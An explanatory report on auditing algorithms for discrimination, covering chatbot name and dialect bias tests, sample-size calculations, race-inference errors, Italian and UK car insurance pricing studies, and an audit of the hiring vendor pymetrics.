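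Wang, Baumann and colleagues included a social bias test of 200 questions that tempt a model to rely on stereotypes. GPT 5.4 Thinking scored better than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but worse through the website (90.8% to 93.9%). The API difference amounts to fewer than three questions, so the reversal could be partly luck. The average gap between websites and APIs across all nine tests is much harder to attribute to luck. The researchers also tried to reproduce the websites' behaviour by changing the API settings and adding publicly circulated versions of the companies' hidden instructions, but this barely changed the accuracy gap. They could not confirm that the website and the API ran exactly the same model, which limits the study but is also a problem for any auditor who relies on an API.

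Systems can change while an auditor is collecting data. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbot websites, notes that companies often update models without announcing it, so a model can change while its name stays the same. If an auditor sends all the applications with male names in March and all those with female names in April, and the employer raises its cut-off score in between, the change will look like sex discrimination. The usual solution is to send both applications in a matched pair at the same time. Wang, Baumann and colleagues held every session until all were ready, then submitted the prompts within seconds of each other. This protects the comparison between groups, but the finding may still be out of date by the time anyone reads it.

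#### How many tests are enough

Outside auditors also often collect too little data. To work out how much she needs, an auditor chooses the smallest difference she wants to detect, the acceptable risk of a false alarm (usually 5%, the significance level) and the desired chance of detecting a real difference (usually 80%, the power). For two separate groups with selection rates p₁ and p₂, the number needed in each group is approximately

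n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

The constants 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to 5% significance and 80% power. For selection rates of 50% and 40%, n is 7.84 × 0.49 ÷ 0.01, or about 384. A slightly more exact formula gives 388, so the auditor needs about 390 cases per group.

| Selection rates | Impact ratio | Cases needed per group |
|---|---|---|
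| 50% and 40% | 0.80 | about 390 |
| 50% and 45% | 0.90 | about 1,560 |
| 10% and 8% | 0.80 | about 3,200 |

An employer who calls back one applicant in ten is much harder to audit than one who calls back half, even if the impact ratio is the same. With only 100 applicants per group, an auditor who observed callback rates of 50% and 40% could not rule out chance.

Paired tests can need far fewer cases than unpaired tests. Suppose the software always gives the same answer to the same résumé, and in 10% of pairs it accepts the man and rejects the woman, but never the reverse. An auditor who sends 80 pairs has roughly an 80% chance of seeing at least six that differ this way. If differences were equally likely to favor either sex, six differing pairs would all favor the same one only about 3% of the time. The advantage of pairing shrinks if a recruiter also makes decisions or if the software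 gives different answers to repeated inputs, because some pairs will then differ at random.

Even company records may include too few people from small groups to measure disparities reliably. An employer with 20,000 applicants may have only a few dozen Black women over 50. Ferrara shows that fixed thresholds such as the four-fifths rule often flag violations that are mostly noise in small groups, while missing real disparities in large ones. Ferrara's alternative includes calculating the smallest disparity an audit could detect in each group, so readers can distinguish "we found no disparity" from "we had too little data to find one".

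### Weaknesses of company data

The most common gap in a company's records is the protected attribute. The hiring vendor pymetrics, for example, lacked data on race for many candidates. In the United States, auditors often infer race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which uses a person's surname and where they live to estimate the probability that they belong to each racial group.

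*Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) tested BISG on a sample of 100,000 people from North Carolina's voter records, which include race. It assigned a person to a group if the estimated probability was above 0.5. Of the people labelled Black, 47% were white and 3% belonged to other groups. Of those labelled white, 14% were Black.

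Errors on this scale can hide a large disparity. Suppose a tool selects 40% of Black applicants and 50% of everyone else, and selects mislabelled people at their real group's rate. Then

measured gap = true gap × (share of Black people among those labelled Black − share of Black people among those labelled white).

With the North Carolina figures, the gap is 10 × (0.50 − 0.14), or about 3.5 percentage points. The impact ratio rises from 0.80 to about 0.93, which would pass the four-fifths rule. The auditor would need about 3,100 people per group, instead of 390, to detect the smaller gap reliably.

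Imana and colleagues similarly prove that, for pairs of ads, errors in inferring race shrink the measured skew but don't create one where none exists. Their proof assumes that the platform's algorithm responds to people's real race. Errors related to the outcome in some other way could have a different effect. Imana and colleagues cite a study of Uber users in which inferred race sometimes overstated disparities and sometimes understated them, but was still useful for detecting their direction.

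Auditors can reduce the error by raising the probability threshold. At 0.7, the share of white people among those labelled Black fell from 47% to 38%. But this excludes people whose names and addresses are less distinctive, leaving a smaller and possibly less typical sample. Imana and colleagues instead use the known error rates to correct the results. In simulations where about 650 people saw each ad, the corrected test detected skews that the uncorrected test missed, in which Black users saw an ad 8% to 26% less often than the normal rate and white users saw it that much more often. But the correction treats the error rates as exactly known, and an auditor needs to measure them on a population like the one she is studying.

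#### Incomplete extracts and privacy protection

A company also has to extract the records from its systems, and an innocent choice at this stage can change the audit's result. Suppose the employer with the employment-gap rule applies it before saving applications to its main database. An export from that database would contain only applicants who passed, so the disparity caused by the rule would not appear in the data. A company could also leave out the rejected applicants deliberately.

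In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher simulated audits on two datasets to measure how much such problems matter. One covered 25,835 people released on parole in the US state of Georgia, and the model predicted whether they would reoffend within three years. The other covered 221,702 people on low incomes in New York State, and the model predicted whether they had public health insurance.

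The researchers trained each model on 70% of the data and audited it for racial disparities on the remaining 30%. They repeated this with 100 random splits to find the range of results that an auditor with good data would get. Then they damaged the audit data in various ways and checked how often the new estimates fell inside that range. For reoffending, they measured the demographic parity gap. For health insurance, they averaged the gaps in true positive and false positive rates. The original models had fairly small disparities, so the researchers also created versions with large ones.

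| What the auditor receives | Estimates inside the good-data range |
|---|---|
| Totals with privacy noise (all audit records, privacy setting ε = 0.5) | 100% |
| 30% of the audit records | 68% on average |
| Records with 1% of key values missing for the disadvantaged group | 72% on average |
| The same incomplete records, but no access to the model or its predictions | 25% on average |
| Synthetic records | 8% at most |

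An estimate that misses the range can still get the direction of a disparity right. Small samples were more likely to mislead when the true disparity was small. In one case, the true gap was 7 percentage points to the disadvantage of Black people. Over 10% of the estimates based on 1,000 records got the direction wrong, as did 25% of those based on 500 records.

When the auditor had to run the model herself, removing information about each person could make the results unreliable. For health insurance, this happened after removing only two or three of the least important input variables, compared with five to seven for reoffending. If the company had already attached the model's predictions to the records, removing the variables did not change the measured gap. An auditor who wants to minimise the personal data she receives should therefore ask for the predictions.

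Missing values caused the most trouble when the simulated auditor had neither the predictions nor the model. In that case, she trained her own copy using the same type of model and the same settings. This worked about as well as having the predictions when the data were complete and she had enough extra records for training. But if values were missing, her copy could learn different rules from the original.

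Privacy noise did little harm to group totals. In differential privacy, a lower value of the setting ε means more noise and stronger protection. With more than 5,000 records, even a strict ε of 0.05 gave usable results, while with 1,000 records the auditor needed an ε of about 0.5. Synthetic data performed very poorly. Data from one generator, PrivBayes, made treatment look equal whether the original disparity was small or large. A company would help an auditor more by providing accurate totals than synthetic records.

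*Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits*, a plain-language summary by Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), concludes that incomplete data hides disparities more often than it exaggerates them. They therefore think people should take a worrying finding seriously even if the data is imperfect. That is a reasonable rule of thumb, but in their own simulations the audit overstated the disparity when the groups were close to parity and values were missing mainly for the disadvantaged group.

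Real audits could easily go worse than these simulations, because the researchers tested one problem at a time and their auditors always knew each person's race and true outcome.

### Chatbots: swapped names and real conversations

Chatbots raise the same problems in a different form, because they may not make a decision that auditors can count. A chatbot could treat people unfairly when an employer asks it to assess their résumés, or it could give worse advice to some of its own users. Research on first-person fairness, meaning fairness to the chatbot's own users, compares the answers different users get to the same request.

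Auditors can easily test models for name bias with artificial tasks. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) had six models fill blanks in sentences by choosing between two first names. Across 300,000 responses, the models preferred names that were older, more popular, more typical of white people and less stereotypically male, though the preferences depended heavily on the sentence. This is good evidence that the models associate names with certain contexts, but it reveals little about how often anyone gets worse help, because users rarely ask a chatbot to do this task.

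OpenAI had access to more realistic material for *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), which used 1.1 million prompts from ChatGPT subscribers, mostly from late 2023. The researchers took the first message of each conversation and generated new answers as if the user had a different name. Another model, GPT-4o, then judged, without being told which answer belonged to which name, whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would reflect a harmful stereotype. Chance variation can produce answers that match a stereotype or reverse it, so the researchers subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes from the rate of ordinary ones.

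The net rate for gender was below 0.1% on a random sample of English prompts for every model tested. It was higher for some creative tasks, exceeding 2% when the oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, wrote stories. The researchers found no significant differences in the quality of answers. GPT-4o's judgements about gender correlated well with those of human raters, at 0.86. For race, the correlations ranged from 0.75 for comparisons between Asian and white users to 0.34 for Hispanic and white users, so the racial results deserve less confidence.

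An outsider would struggle to reproduce OpenAI's study of ChatGPT. At a rate of 0.1%, they would expect one net case of stereotyping in 1,000 prompts, and they don't have a random sample of what people ask. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that privacy prevents others from repeating their exact analysis. They published instructions for imitating ChatGPT's treatment of user profiles through the API, but later work by Wang, Baumann and colleagues suggests that an imitation may not match the real product. Results also depended on how ChatGPT got the user's name. In OpenAI's study, stereotype rates were about twice as high when the name came from ChatGPT's memory feature as when it came from a profile the user had written.

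OpenAI's method uses real prompts, but it is still a paired test. It estimates the treatment part of a disparity on a realistic mix of requests and leaves out the composition part. If women and men ask about different things or write differently, swapping names won't show how that affects the answers they get. Eloundou and colleagues list writing style and topic among the things their method misses. They also studied only the first message, so they could not measure whether small differences build up over a conversation.

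Later research suggests that writing style matters a great deal. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent three models, including GPT-5.2, 14.8 million prompts asking for health, salary and legal advice. They indicated the user's race through a first name, African American English, previous conversations with real people, or an explicit statement. The right answer to each question didn't depend on race.

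When names signaled a user's race, the models' answers to Black and white users differed little or not at all on average. Dialect and explicit statements of race often did produce a difference. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, the direction of that difference depended on which marker of race the researchers used. Three lists of names changed the models' answers in almost identical ways, with correlations of about 0.99, while the changes caused by dialect had an average correlation of only 0.49 with those caused by other markers. An auditor could therefore repeat a name test with new names, get the same reassuring result, and still miss how the chatbot treats people who write in a dialect.

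*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) reports that disparities depend on how the researcher signals a user's identity, and that very explicit signals produce stronger bias than subtle ones. People rarely state their race before asking for salary advice, so tests that include such statements may exaggerate the bias users normally experience.

Results from names alone remain mixed. Abeliuk and colleagues asked three models for advice in Spanish using Chilean names associated with high or low social status. Differences were mostly small but larger for employment. GPT-4o mini responded more positively to high-status names, Qwen-2.5 to low-status names, and Qwen-3.6 showed no significant difference in tone. The researchers didn't correct for testing many topics, models and measures, so the employment result could be partly chance. Vohra and Ravikiran did correct for multiple tests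 in a study of hiring, lending and medical decisions, described in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), and none of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant. Asking the model to rank applicants instead of rating them changed the results about as much as changing the applicants' demographic group did.

Artificial inputs aren't always misleading. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that bias measured with artificial sentences correlated strongly with bias measured with real text, such as news articles and social media posts. However, the study examined bias toward subjects such as politicians, companies and countries. A similar check would be needed to show that the result also holds for how models treat users.

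OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5.6 still lists a first-person fairness evaluation. Its report for GPT-5.5 describes using a sample resembling real traffic, with identifying details removed, to estimate how often the model produces forbidden content. Outsiders don't have access to this traffic.

Outsiders can instead recruit users and ask them about their race and sex, as Wang, Ho and Koyejo did. This captures people's real accounts and histories without the company's help, but it limits the scale of the audit. The researchers kept their survey to 13 prompts because participants dropped out of longer ones. Abeliuk and colleagues would like a large collection of real conversations with users' demographic information, but they recognise that building one would raise problems of consent and the risk of identifying people from what they wrote.

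## Attributing a disparity to a company: insurance quotes from comparison sites, insurers' websites and insurers' records

An auditor who finds that foreign-born drivers pay more for car insurance still has to show which insurer charges them more. Car insurance is a good market for studying this because auditors can get prices from comparison sites, insurers' websites and insurers' records. Researchers in Italy have compared prices on comparison sites and insurers' websites, while the UK regulator has analysed insurers' records.

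### Prices on an Italian comparison site

Italian drivers must buy liability insurance, and comparison sites accounted for 48% of motor premiums in 2017. EU law bars insurers from setting prices by sex, even if men and women have different accident rates. In 2014, Italy's insurance supervisor, IVASS, made a non-binding request that insurers also stop using country of birth.

In *Algorithmic Audit of Italian Car Insurance* (2021), Fabris, Mishler and colleagues tested whether prices followed these rules. They created 2,592 driver profiles by combining two sexes, six birthplaces, three ages, three cities of residence, two cars, two annual mileages and six claims histories. Removing the 18-year-olds with cars too powerful for them to drive legally left 2,160 profiles.

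The researchers entered the profiles on a popular comparison site over 17 days in July 2020. They worked in blocks of 12 profiles that differed only in sex and birthplace, in random order. They planned to repeat the first profile at the end of each block to measure how much prices changed for unrelated reasons, but because of a design error, only 71 of the 180 blocks included the repeat.

The site returned 19,608 quotes from nine insurers.

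| Change to the profile | Median change in the cheapest quote | Median change in the average of the five cheapest | Pairs within €5 (five cheapest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Rome instead of Milan | +€10 | +€7 | 5% |
| Born in Naples instead of Milan | +€27 | +€53 | 6% |
| Born in Romania instead of Milan | +€17 | +€39 | 9% |
| Born in Ghana instead of Milan | +€57 | +€84 | 5% |
| Born in Laos instead of Milan | +€56 | +€78 | 6% |
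| Female instead of male | €0 | €0 | 39% |
| No change (repeated profile) | €0 | €0 | 89% |

Price differences by birthplace mostly favoured drivers born in Milan. Sex also changed prices, but in both directions. For one woman in twenty, the average of the five cheapest quotes was at least €187 higher than for an otherwise identical man, and for another one in twenty it was at least €173 lower.

Some insurers were also missing from the results for certain drivers. One quoted for everyone except 18-year-olds. Another quoted for all profiles from Rome and Milan but only 26% of those from Naples. On average, 18-year-olds saw 7.1 quotes and 32-year-olds saw 9.8. In 17% of cases, repeating a profile changed the number of quotes by one, which is far too little to explain the difference between age groups.

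Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues (2025), in *Testing software for non-discrimination*, updated the audit with 7,680 queries on a comparison site in January 2024 and found that the birthplace gap remained. Relative to identical drivers born in Milan, the median increase in the five-quote average was €252 for drivers born in Morocco, €128 for those born in China and €113 for those born in Naples. The pattern of missing quotes was less clear than in 2020. One insurer quoted less often for high-risk drivers, but two others appeared only or almost only for drivers with the worst claims history.

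### Why the insurer may not be responsible

Fabris and colleagues recognised that the comparison site could have caused some of these differences. Four of the nine insurers did not appear to use sex or birthplace, so the site was probably not adding the same surcharge to every insurer's quotes. But a result from a comparison site can still be wrong about a particular insurer.

One reason is that a comparison site uses a single form for many insurers, while the insurers themselves ask different questions. Pietravalle, Garavello and Enwereuzor (*Relazione sul monitoraggio delle polizze RC auto*) examined the websites of 36 Italian insurers in 2011 for COSPE, a non-profit organisation, and completed quotes with 30 of them. Twenty-two of the 30 did not ask for citizenship, birthplace or the Italian tax code, which encodes place of birth. Five asked for citizenship, two for birthplace and one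 for the tax code.

One of the insurers, Con Te, also asked foreign-born customers when they had moved to Italy. A comparison site that leaves out this question has to send the insurer a blank or a default answer. If the default is that a driver born in Ghana arrived last year, the insurer might charge extra for inexperience on Italian roads. The auditor would then wrongly attribute the extra charge to the driver's birthplace.

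Insurers can also charge different prices through different channels. For example, an insurer might add a comparison site's commission to the price or sell a cheaper product only through the site. Fabris and colleagues cite industry reports suggesting that comparison sites have little or no effect on prices, but this may not be true of every insurer.

Missing quotes can also create a price gap even when every insurer charges men and women the same. Suppose one insurer charges everybody €400 and another charges everybody €500. If the €400 quote is missing from a woman's results, her cheapest price is €100 higher than a man's. In the Italian data, among the 5% of pairs in which the cheapest quote most favoured the man, the insurer that offered the man's cheapest quote was missing from the woman's results 84% of the time. An auditor should therefore compare each insurer's prices separately and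 report missing quotes as a separate finding.

A missing quote may mean that the insurer turned the driver away, that the site hid the offer, or that the connection failed. In 2014, IVASS tested seven profiles on six comparison sites and noticed that riskier drivers seemed to get fewer quotes. Some of the sites blamed timeouts, but IVASS could not determine whether that was true. The larger audit makes timeouts an unlikely explanation for the clearest patterns, since a technical fault would hardly affect every 18-year-old and nobody else. The audit doesn't show whether the site or the insurer withheld the quotes.

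### Repeating the test on an insurer's own website

To check whether the comparison site was responsible, Fabris and colleagues reran part of the test on one insurer's website in December 2020. They chose an insurance product that had always appeared on the comparison site for 32-year-olds with good claims histories. They collected 288 quotes and 24 repeats.

| Change to the profile | Median change on the comparison site | Median change on the insurer's website |
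|---|---|---|
| Born in Rome instead of Milan | +€23 | +€16 |
| Born in Naples instead of Milan | +€143 | +€144 |
| Born in Romania instead of Milan | +€6 | €0 |
| Born in Ghana instead of Milan | +€243 | +€213 |
| Born in Laos instead of Milan | +€243 | +€213 |
| Female instead of male | €0 | €0 |

This is strong evidence that the insurer's own pricing caused the gaps for drivers born in Naples, Ghana and Laos. It also weakens a defence another insurer had given Italy's anti-discrimination office, that birthplace was a proxy for the country where a driver got their licence. The insurer's website asked when the driver had moved to Italy, and the researchers put the move two years before the driver got a licence. Only 69 citizens of Laos lived in Italy, so the insurer could hardly have estimated their risk from claims. The identical medians for Ghana and Laos suggest that it grouped countries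 together.

The check covered one product and a narrow group of drivers, so it cannot confirm the result for the other eight insurers. Because the researchers collected the two sets of prices about five months apart, they also could not precisely measure the site's effect on prices.

An auditor who wants to attribute a gap to a named insurer could improve on this check as follows:

1. Find the same product on both sites and record every question on each form, including answers the site fills in automatically.
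2. Enter both profiles in each pair on both sites within the same hour, in random order.
3. Repeat some profiles unchanged on each site to measure ordinary price movements.
4. Calculate the gap within each pair, then compare the gaps between the two sites.
5. Try the insurer's own website for every profile that got no quote from that insurer on the comparison site.

When checking a comparison site against an insurer's website, comparing the price gap between drivers is better than comparing prices, because a fixed fee added by the comparison site doesn't change the gap. If the insurer charges a Milan-born driver €500 and a foreign-born driver €600, and the comparison site adds €20 to both prices, the gap is €100 on both sites. If the comparison site adds 10% instead, the prices become €550 and €660 and the gap grows to €110, but the foreign-born driver still pays 1.2 times as much. The auditor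 should therefore compare ratios as well as differences.

| Comparison site | Insurer's own website | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | Same gap | The insurer's pricing |
| Gap | No gap | The site's form or defaults, or different pricing for that channel |
| No gap | Gap | The site does not pass on the relevant answer, or the insurer ignores it in that channel |
| No quote | Quote | A fault, if a second attempt works; otherwise the site or the insurer is withholding the quote |
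| No quote | No quote | The insurer is turning the driver away, or its website is faulty |

Even with this procedure, an auditor can't tell whether the insurer or the comparison site withheld a quote that appears only on the insurer's website. To find out, the auditor would need the comparison site's logs or its contract with the insurer. This matters legally because Italian law requires insurers to cover every driver and intermediaries to tell customers about the prices of all the insurers they work with.

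#### Time and blocked access

A query on the comparison site returned between 5 and 12 quotes, while a query on an insurer's own website usually gives only that insurer's price. Repeating all 2,160 profiles with nine insurers would take 19,440 queries. Repeating the smaller test that Fabris and colleagues used, which had 312 queries including repeats, would take 2,808. Programs could run either test in a few weeks without overloading any website, but each insurer's site would need its own program. If the websites blocked these programs, an auditor who spent five minutes filling in each form by hand would need 234 hours for the smaller test.

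The comparison site in the 2024 audit blocked automated data collection even though Rondina and colleagues used several internet addresses. They added manual tests and dropped some of the ages, birthplaces and other values from the original design. Queries to insurers' own websites can also fail for other reasons. Of the 36 insurers in the COSPE study, two did not offer online quotes and four had websites that failed before giving a price.

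#### Naming insurers

The COSPE study shows that direct queries can link price differences to named companies. The researchers entered the real details of two Italian women, then changed only the name and the answer about nationality, birthplace or tax code. Six insurers quoted higher prices for Moroccans than for Italians. In July 2011, for example, Quixa quoted about €548 for an Italian and €1,100 for a Moroccan with otherwise identical details. HDI quoted the same price for all nationalities, and Genialloyd quoted slightly less for Moroccans than for Italians in two of the three rounds.

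Campaigners used evidence of this kind in court. According to Cronache di ordinario razzismo, an Italian anti-racism website, two legal associations asked a Milan court to stop Quixa and another insurer from using citizenship to set prices. Quixa's quotes had ranged from €414 for Italians to €625 for Cameroonians. The website also reports that the insurer Admiral settled a similar case by agreeing to stop varying its prices by nationality.

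Fabris and colleagues did not name the insurers in their audit. A reporter for AlgorithmWatch's *Costly birthplace* followed their method on comparison sites and identified four insurers whose prices varied with birthplace: Genertel, Mps, Quixa and Con.Te. A decade earlier, the COSPE study had found higher prices for Moroccans on Quixa's and Con.Te's own websites, which makes the results for those two more convincing.

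The evidence against Genertel is weaker. Genertel denied using birthplace to set prices, and in 2011 its website did not ask for birthplace, citizenship or tax code. The form may have changed since, so an auditor would need to test the current website to check the denial.

Genertel also argued that the price for an invented driver can change because the driver matches nobody in its databases. The researchers replied that an insurer would then be giving invalid quotes to any real customer not yet in its databases. That is a good answer to the claim that such tests are meaningless, but failed matches could still affect some prices.

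#### Regulators' responses in Italy

In a November 2014 letter to insurers, IVASS described surcharges based on country of birth as highly discriminatory, according to Cronache di ordinario razzismo. Prices still differed by birthplace in the results from January 2024. IVASS and Italy's competition authority opened a joint inquiry into motor insurance in June 2026. It covers price comparison and the system that adjusts premiums for past claims, as reported in QuiFinanza's *Assicurazioni auto troppe care, parte l'indagine Antitrust* (2026).

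QuiFinanza's *Riforma Rc auto, stop alla differenza Nord-Sud* (2026) reports that in November Italian deputies were discussing a reform to stop postcodes from affecting premiums. The reform would address price differences based on where drivers live rather than where they were born. Rondina and colleagues found that living in Naples instead of Milan raised the average of the five cheapest quotes by a median of €278, a larger increase than for any birthplace they tested.

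### Testing a price gap on insurers' records

Mps, one of the insurers that AlgorithmWatch named, defended its prices by saying that people who live away from their birthplace drive less and use quieter roads, so they make fewer claims. An auditor can test this explanation with claims records but not with quotes, which don't show what drivers cost the insurer. Claims records are less important when the law forbids pricing by a characteristic outright, as it does for sex, because the insurer cannot use accident rates to justify the disparity. They are essential when a disparity may have a legitimate cause, as in a UK dispute over ethnicity and car insurance.

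#### Citizens Advice's findings

Citizens Advice's *Discriminatory pricing* (2022) raised the concern that people of colour were paying an "ethnicity penalty". The charity had data on 25,140 people who sought debt advice in 2021. People of colour reported spending an average of £250 a year more on car insurance than white people did. Citizens Advice said that age, sex and income did not explain the difference.

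The charity also requested quotes for invented customers. The Independent's *Motorists paying ‘ethnicity penalty’ for car insurance, says Citizens Advice* reports that the charity made 649 requests using six customer profiles in eight English postcodes, keeping most details the same. Prices were at least £280 a year higher in postcodes where most residents were from ethnic minorities. The charity found no statistically significant difference between customers with different names. The price gap was therefore between areas, so white residents of the postcodes with higher quotes would also pay more.

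The Association of British Insurers told Insurance Times that insurers never use ethnicity to set prices and pointed out that Citizens Advice had called its own research exploratory. The denial doesn't address the concern about indirect discrimination. Citizens Advice argued that insurers must show that a practice with unequal effects is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, even if they don't collect data on ethnicity.

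#### The regulator's test

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK insurers, has since tested the concern on insurers' own data. In *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales*, Barakov, Barrett and colleagues analysed 6.1 million policy records from 2019 to early 2024, supplied by insurers representing 57% of the market. The insurers had no records of customers' ethnicity, so the researchers used census figures for neighbourhoods of about 1,000 to 3,000 people.

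They compared premiums after adjusting for the following:

- the claims cost that the insurer expected from the policy
- the customer's age group
- whether the area was urban or rural
- how long the customer had held the policy and whether it renewed automatically
- the insurer and type of policy
- other unmeasured differences between neighbourhoods

The adjustments removed most of the price gap. For Luton, where 43% of residents are from ethnic minorities, the difference fell from almost £300 a year to £28, on an average premium of £627. This was one of the largest remaining differences. For Ipswich, where 6% of residents are from ethnic minorities, the remaining difference was £4.

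Barakov, Barrett and colleagues, in *Annexes for Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity*, give the full regression. Its main part is

log(premium) = 0.832 × log(expected claims cost) + 0.178 × minority share of the area + other terms.

In the model, a 10% rise in expected claims goes with a premium about 8% higher. The second coefficient implies that an area where everyone is from an ethnic minority would have premiums about 19% higher than an all-white area with the same expected claims and other characteristics. Applying this directly to Luton's 43% gives a difference of about £46, which is more than the published £28 but far below £300.

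Reynolds, an FCA director, concludes in *Motor insurance pricing and local area ethnicity* that differences in risk overwhelmingly explain the differences in price. Reynolds says the regulator does not know what causes the remainder and probably cannot know. Possible causes include driving convictions, insurers' fixed costs and extra charges where risk is harder to estimate. As a remedy, the FCA proposes reducing the cost of claims, whereas Citizens Advice had wanted the regulator to make insurers audit and justify their prices.

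#### What claims data add

The FCA's conclusion depends on whether the insurers' expected claims costs are accurate. Suppose an insurer charges 1.2 times the claims costs it expects. It expects £500 per driver in one area and £350 in another, so it charges £600 and £420. Its forecasts would explain the whole £180 gap, but someone collecting quotes would see only the gap.

But suppose drivers in the expensive area actually cost £400 each. At the same markup they should pay £480, so the insurer is overcharging them by £120. An audit that adjusts for expected claims would miss this because the mistake is in the forecast, but comparing prices with actual claims would reveal it.

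Barakov and colleagues therefore compared the expected cost of claims with the actual cost. Expected costs exceeded actual costs by a fairly constant amount in most areas, and by slightly more in the tenth of areas with the highest minority share. As a percentage of expected costs, the excess was smaller in areas with more minority residents. This is evidence against a large bias in the forecasts, but the data were poor. Actual claims were missing or zero for 53% of policies, and the researchers often could not tell whether a zero meant nobody had claimed. They could not run their main analysis with actual claims in place of expected ones.

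The records also leave out drivers who saw a high quote and did not buy, because they cover only people who bought insurance. The researchers removed about half of the original data, some of it because it came from outside England and Wales. They estimated that 12.4% of the remaining policies belonged to people from ethnic minorities, who made up 18.3% of the population. Neighbourhood averages cannot show whether a Black driver pays more than a white neighbour with the same history. The charity's test with different names addressed that question more directly, though on a much smaller scale.

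The FCA's published results also don't clear or implicate any particular insurer, because its model estimates one average relationship between ethnicity and price across all the companies. If one of ten equally large insurers added an unexplained £150 in Luton and the others added nothing, the average increase would be £15. The FCA's data include an identifier for each company, so it could check for this by analysing each company separately. Outsiders don't have those records, but they could collect quotes from insurers' own websites to suggest where the regulator should look first.

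## Coverage: what three studies of one hiring vendor could see

A hiring vendor's average can hide a disparity at one of its clients, just as the FCA's average across insurers could hide a surcharge at one of them. The best-documented example is pymetrics, a US company that assesses job applicants with online games. Researchers from Northeastern University audited its code in 2020, and the company's researchers published overall results for real applicants. A Stanford-led group later analysed about 4.2 million applications.

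The code audit found that pymetrics carried out the fairness checks it had promised, and the company's analysis found no disparity large enough to prompt scrutiny. The Stanford group found adverse impact on Black applicants in about one in ten of the positions it could test. Adverse impact here means an impact ratio below 0.8 and a gap too large to attribute to chance. These findings are compatible because each study covered a different part of the system.

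### How pymetrics screened applicants

Applicants played at least 12 games designed to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics had 50 or more successful employees play the same games, then trained a model to distinguish them from other players. Applicants who played like the successful employees got higher scores. The employer received a recommendation for each applicant, and a human reviewer was unlikely to consider anyone the model didn't recommend.

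Before releasing a model, pymetrics tested it on a "bias group", typically more than 10,000 earlier players who had volunteered their race and sex. The company said it released a model only if the impact ratio was at least 0.8 at both of its usual cut-offs, the 50th and 70th percentiles of scores.

### The 2020 audit of the code

Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, checked whether pymetrics really did this. They called their work a cooperative audit, meaning that the company gave outsiders privileged access under a contract. They asked five questions:

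1. Does the code correctly apply the four-fifths rule to the racial, ethnic and sex categories used by the EEOC?
2. Do the models use race or sex as inputs?
3. Could a client get a biased model past the checks by supplying faulty or manipulated data?
4. Does pymetrics have safeguards against mistakes or misconduct by its own staff?
5. Does the way pymetrics prepares its data make the fairness test misleading?

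The auditors received source code, internal documents and eight notebooks, files in which data scientists build a model step by step. One notebook was a blank template and seven came from completed client projects, but only one of them came with its full data. For comparison, pymetrics had more than 600 active client projects between January and October 2020.

The code calculated impact ratios correctly, and the models did not use race, sex or obvious substitutes such as postcodes. The auditors then played the part of a dishonest client. For example, they supplied artificial employee data dominated by white men to see whether pymetrics would unknowingly release a biased model. Each time, the software either found a model that passed the four-fifths rule or failed to produce one.

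The human safeguards were less strict. Nothing in the software stopped a data scientist from skipping the fairness test and uploading a model. Instead, pymetrics relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist. The auditors considered this reasonable protection against carelessness, and noted that two employees would have to collude to release a biased model on purpose.

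To check data preparation, the auditors looked at missing game results. pymetrics replaced each missing value with the median for all players. Black players had more missing values than other groups, so this could have distorted the test. The auditors filled the gaps in six other ways and retested the same model, but the impact ratios barely changed. The model passed the four-fifths rule at cut-offs up to the 80th percentile, so an employer that wanted only the top 10% of applicants would have needed a separate check.

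#### Payment and independence

pymetrics paid for the audit through a grant to the university. Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, report that the money came in instalments and that all of it arrived before they delivered their findings. They published the contract and budget, and did not tell pymetrics which tests they planned to run. The company had 30 days to fix any problems before the auditors discussed them publicly, but the auditors had the final say over what they wrote.

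The auditors defended accepting payment on the grounds that many academics and journalists could not afford to work for nothing, and that unpaid audits would exploit graduate students. A company that pays in advance cannot withhold the fee if it dislikes the result, but the auditors may still hope for repeat business.

The contract also limited what readers could learn. The public report omits the auditors' detailed explanation of how pymetrics trained its models, which they removed at the company's request. Four pymetrics employees co-authored the conference paper, though the paper states that the company did not alter the audit's methods or results.

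#### What the audit left out

The auditors agreed in advance not to question the four-fifths rule, the choice of racial and sex categories, or the decision not to test combinations such as Black women. They did not examine whether the games predicted job performance. Most importantly, they did not examine pymetrics' annual testing of models already in use, or check the company's claim that it retired and replaced any model that failed.

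A model can pass a fairness test on the bias group and still fail it on the people who apply. Suppose 60% of white players and 55% of Black players in the bias group pass, giving an impact ratio of 0.92. An employer then receives many applications from its former interns, who are mostly white and whom it chose for the same traits the model rewards. If 75% of white applicants and 55% of Black applicants pass, the ratio falls to 0.73, even though the model hasn't changed.

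Wilson and colleagues recognised that they could not confirm the bias group resembled real applicants, and described testing after release as a reasonable way to catch any differences. The audit is good evidence that the company had built the promised checks into its standard process by summer 2020, but it did not measure what happened to applicants, so it does not establish that pymetrics is fair.

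### How pooled figures hide a disparity

For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained the records needed to measure this. Their data covered 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, between December 2018 and December 2022. The data included each applicant's score and recommendation, and their race if they had given it.

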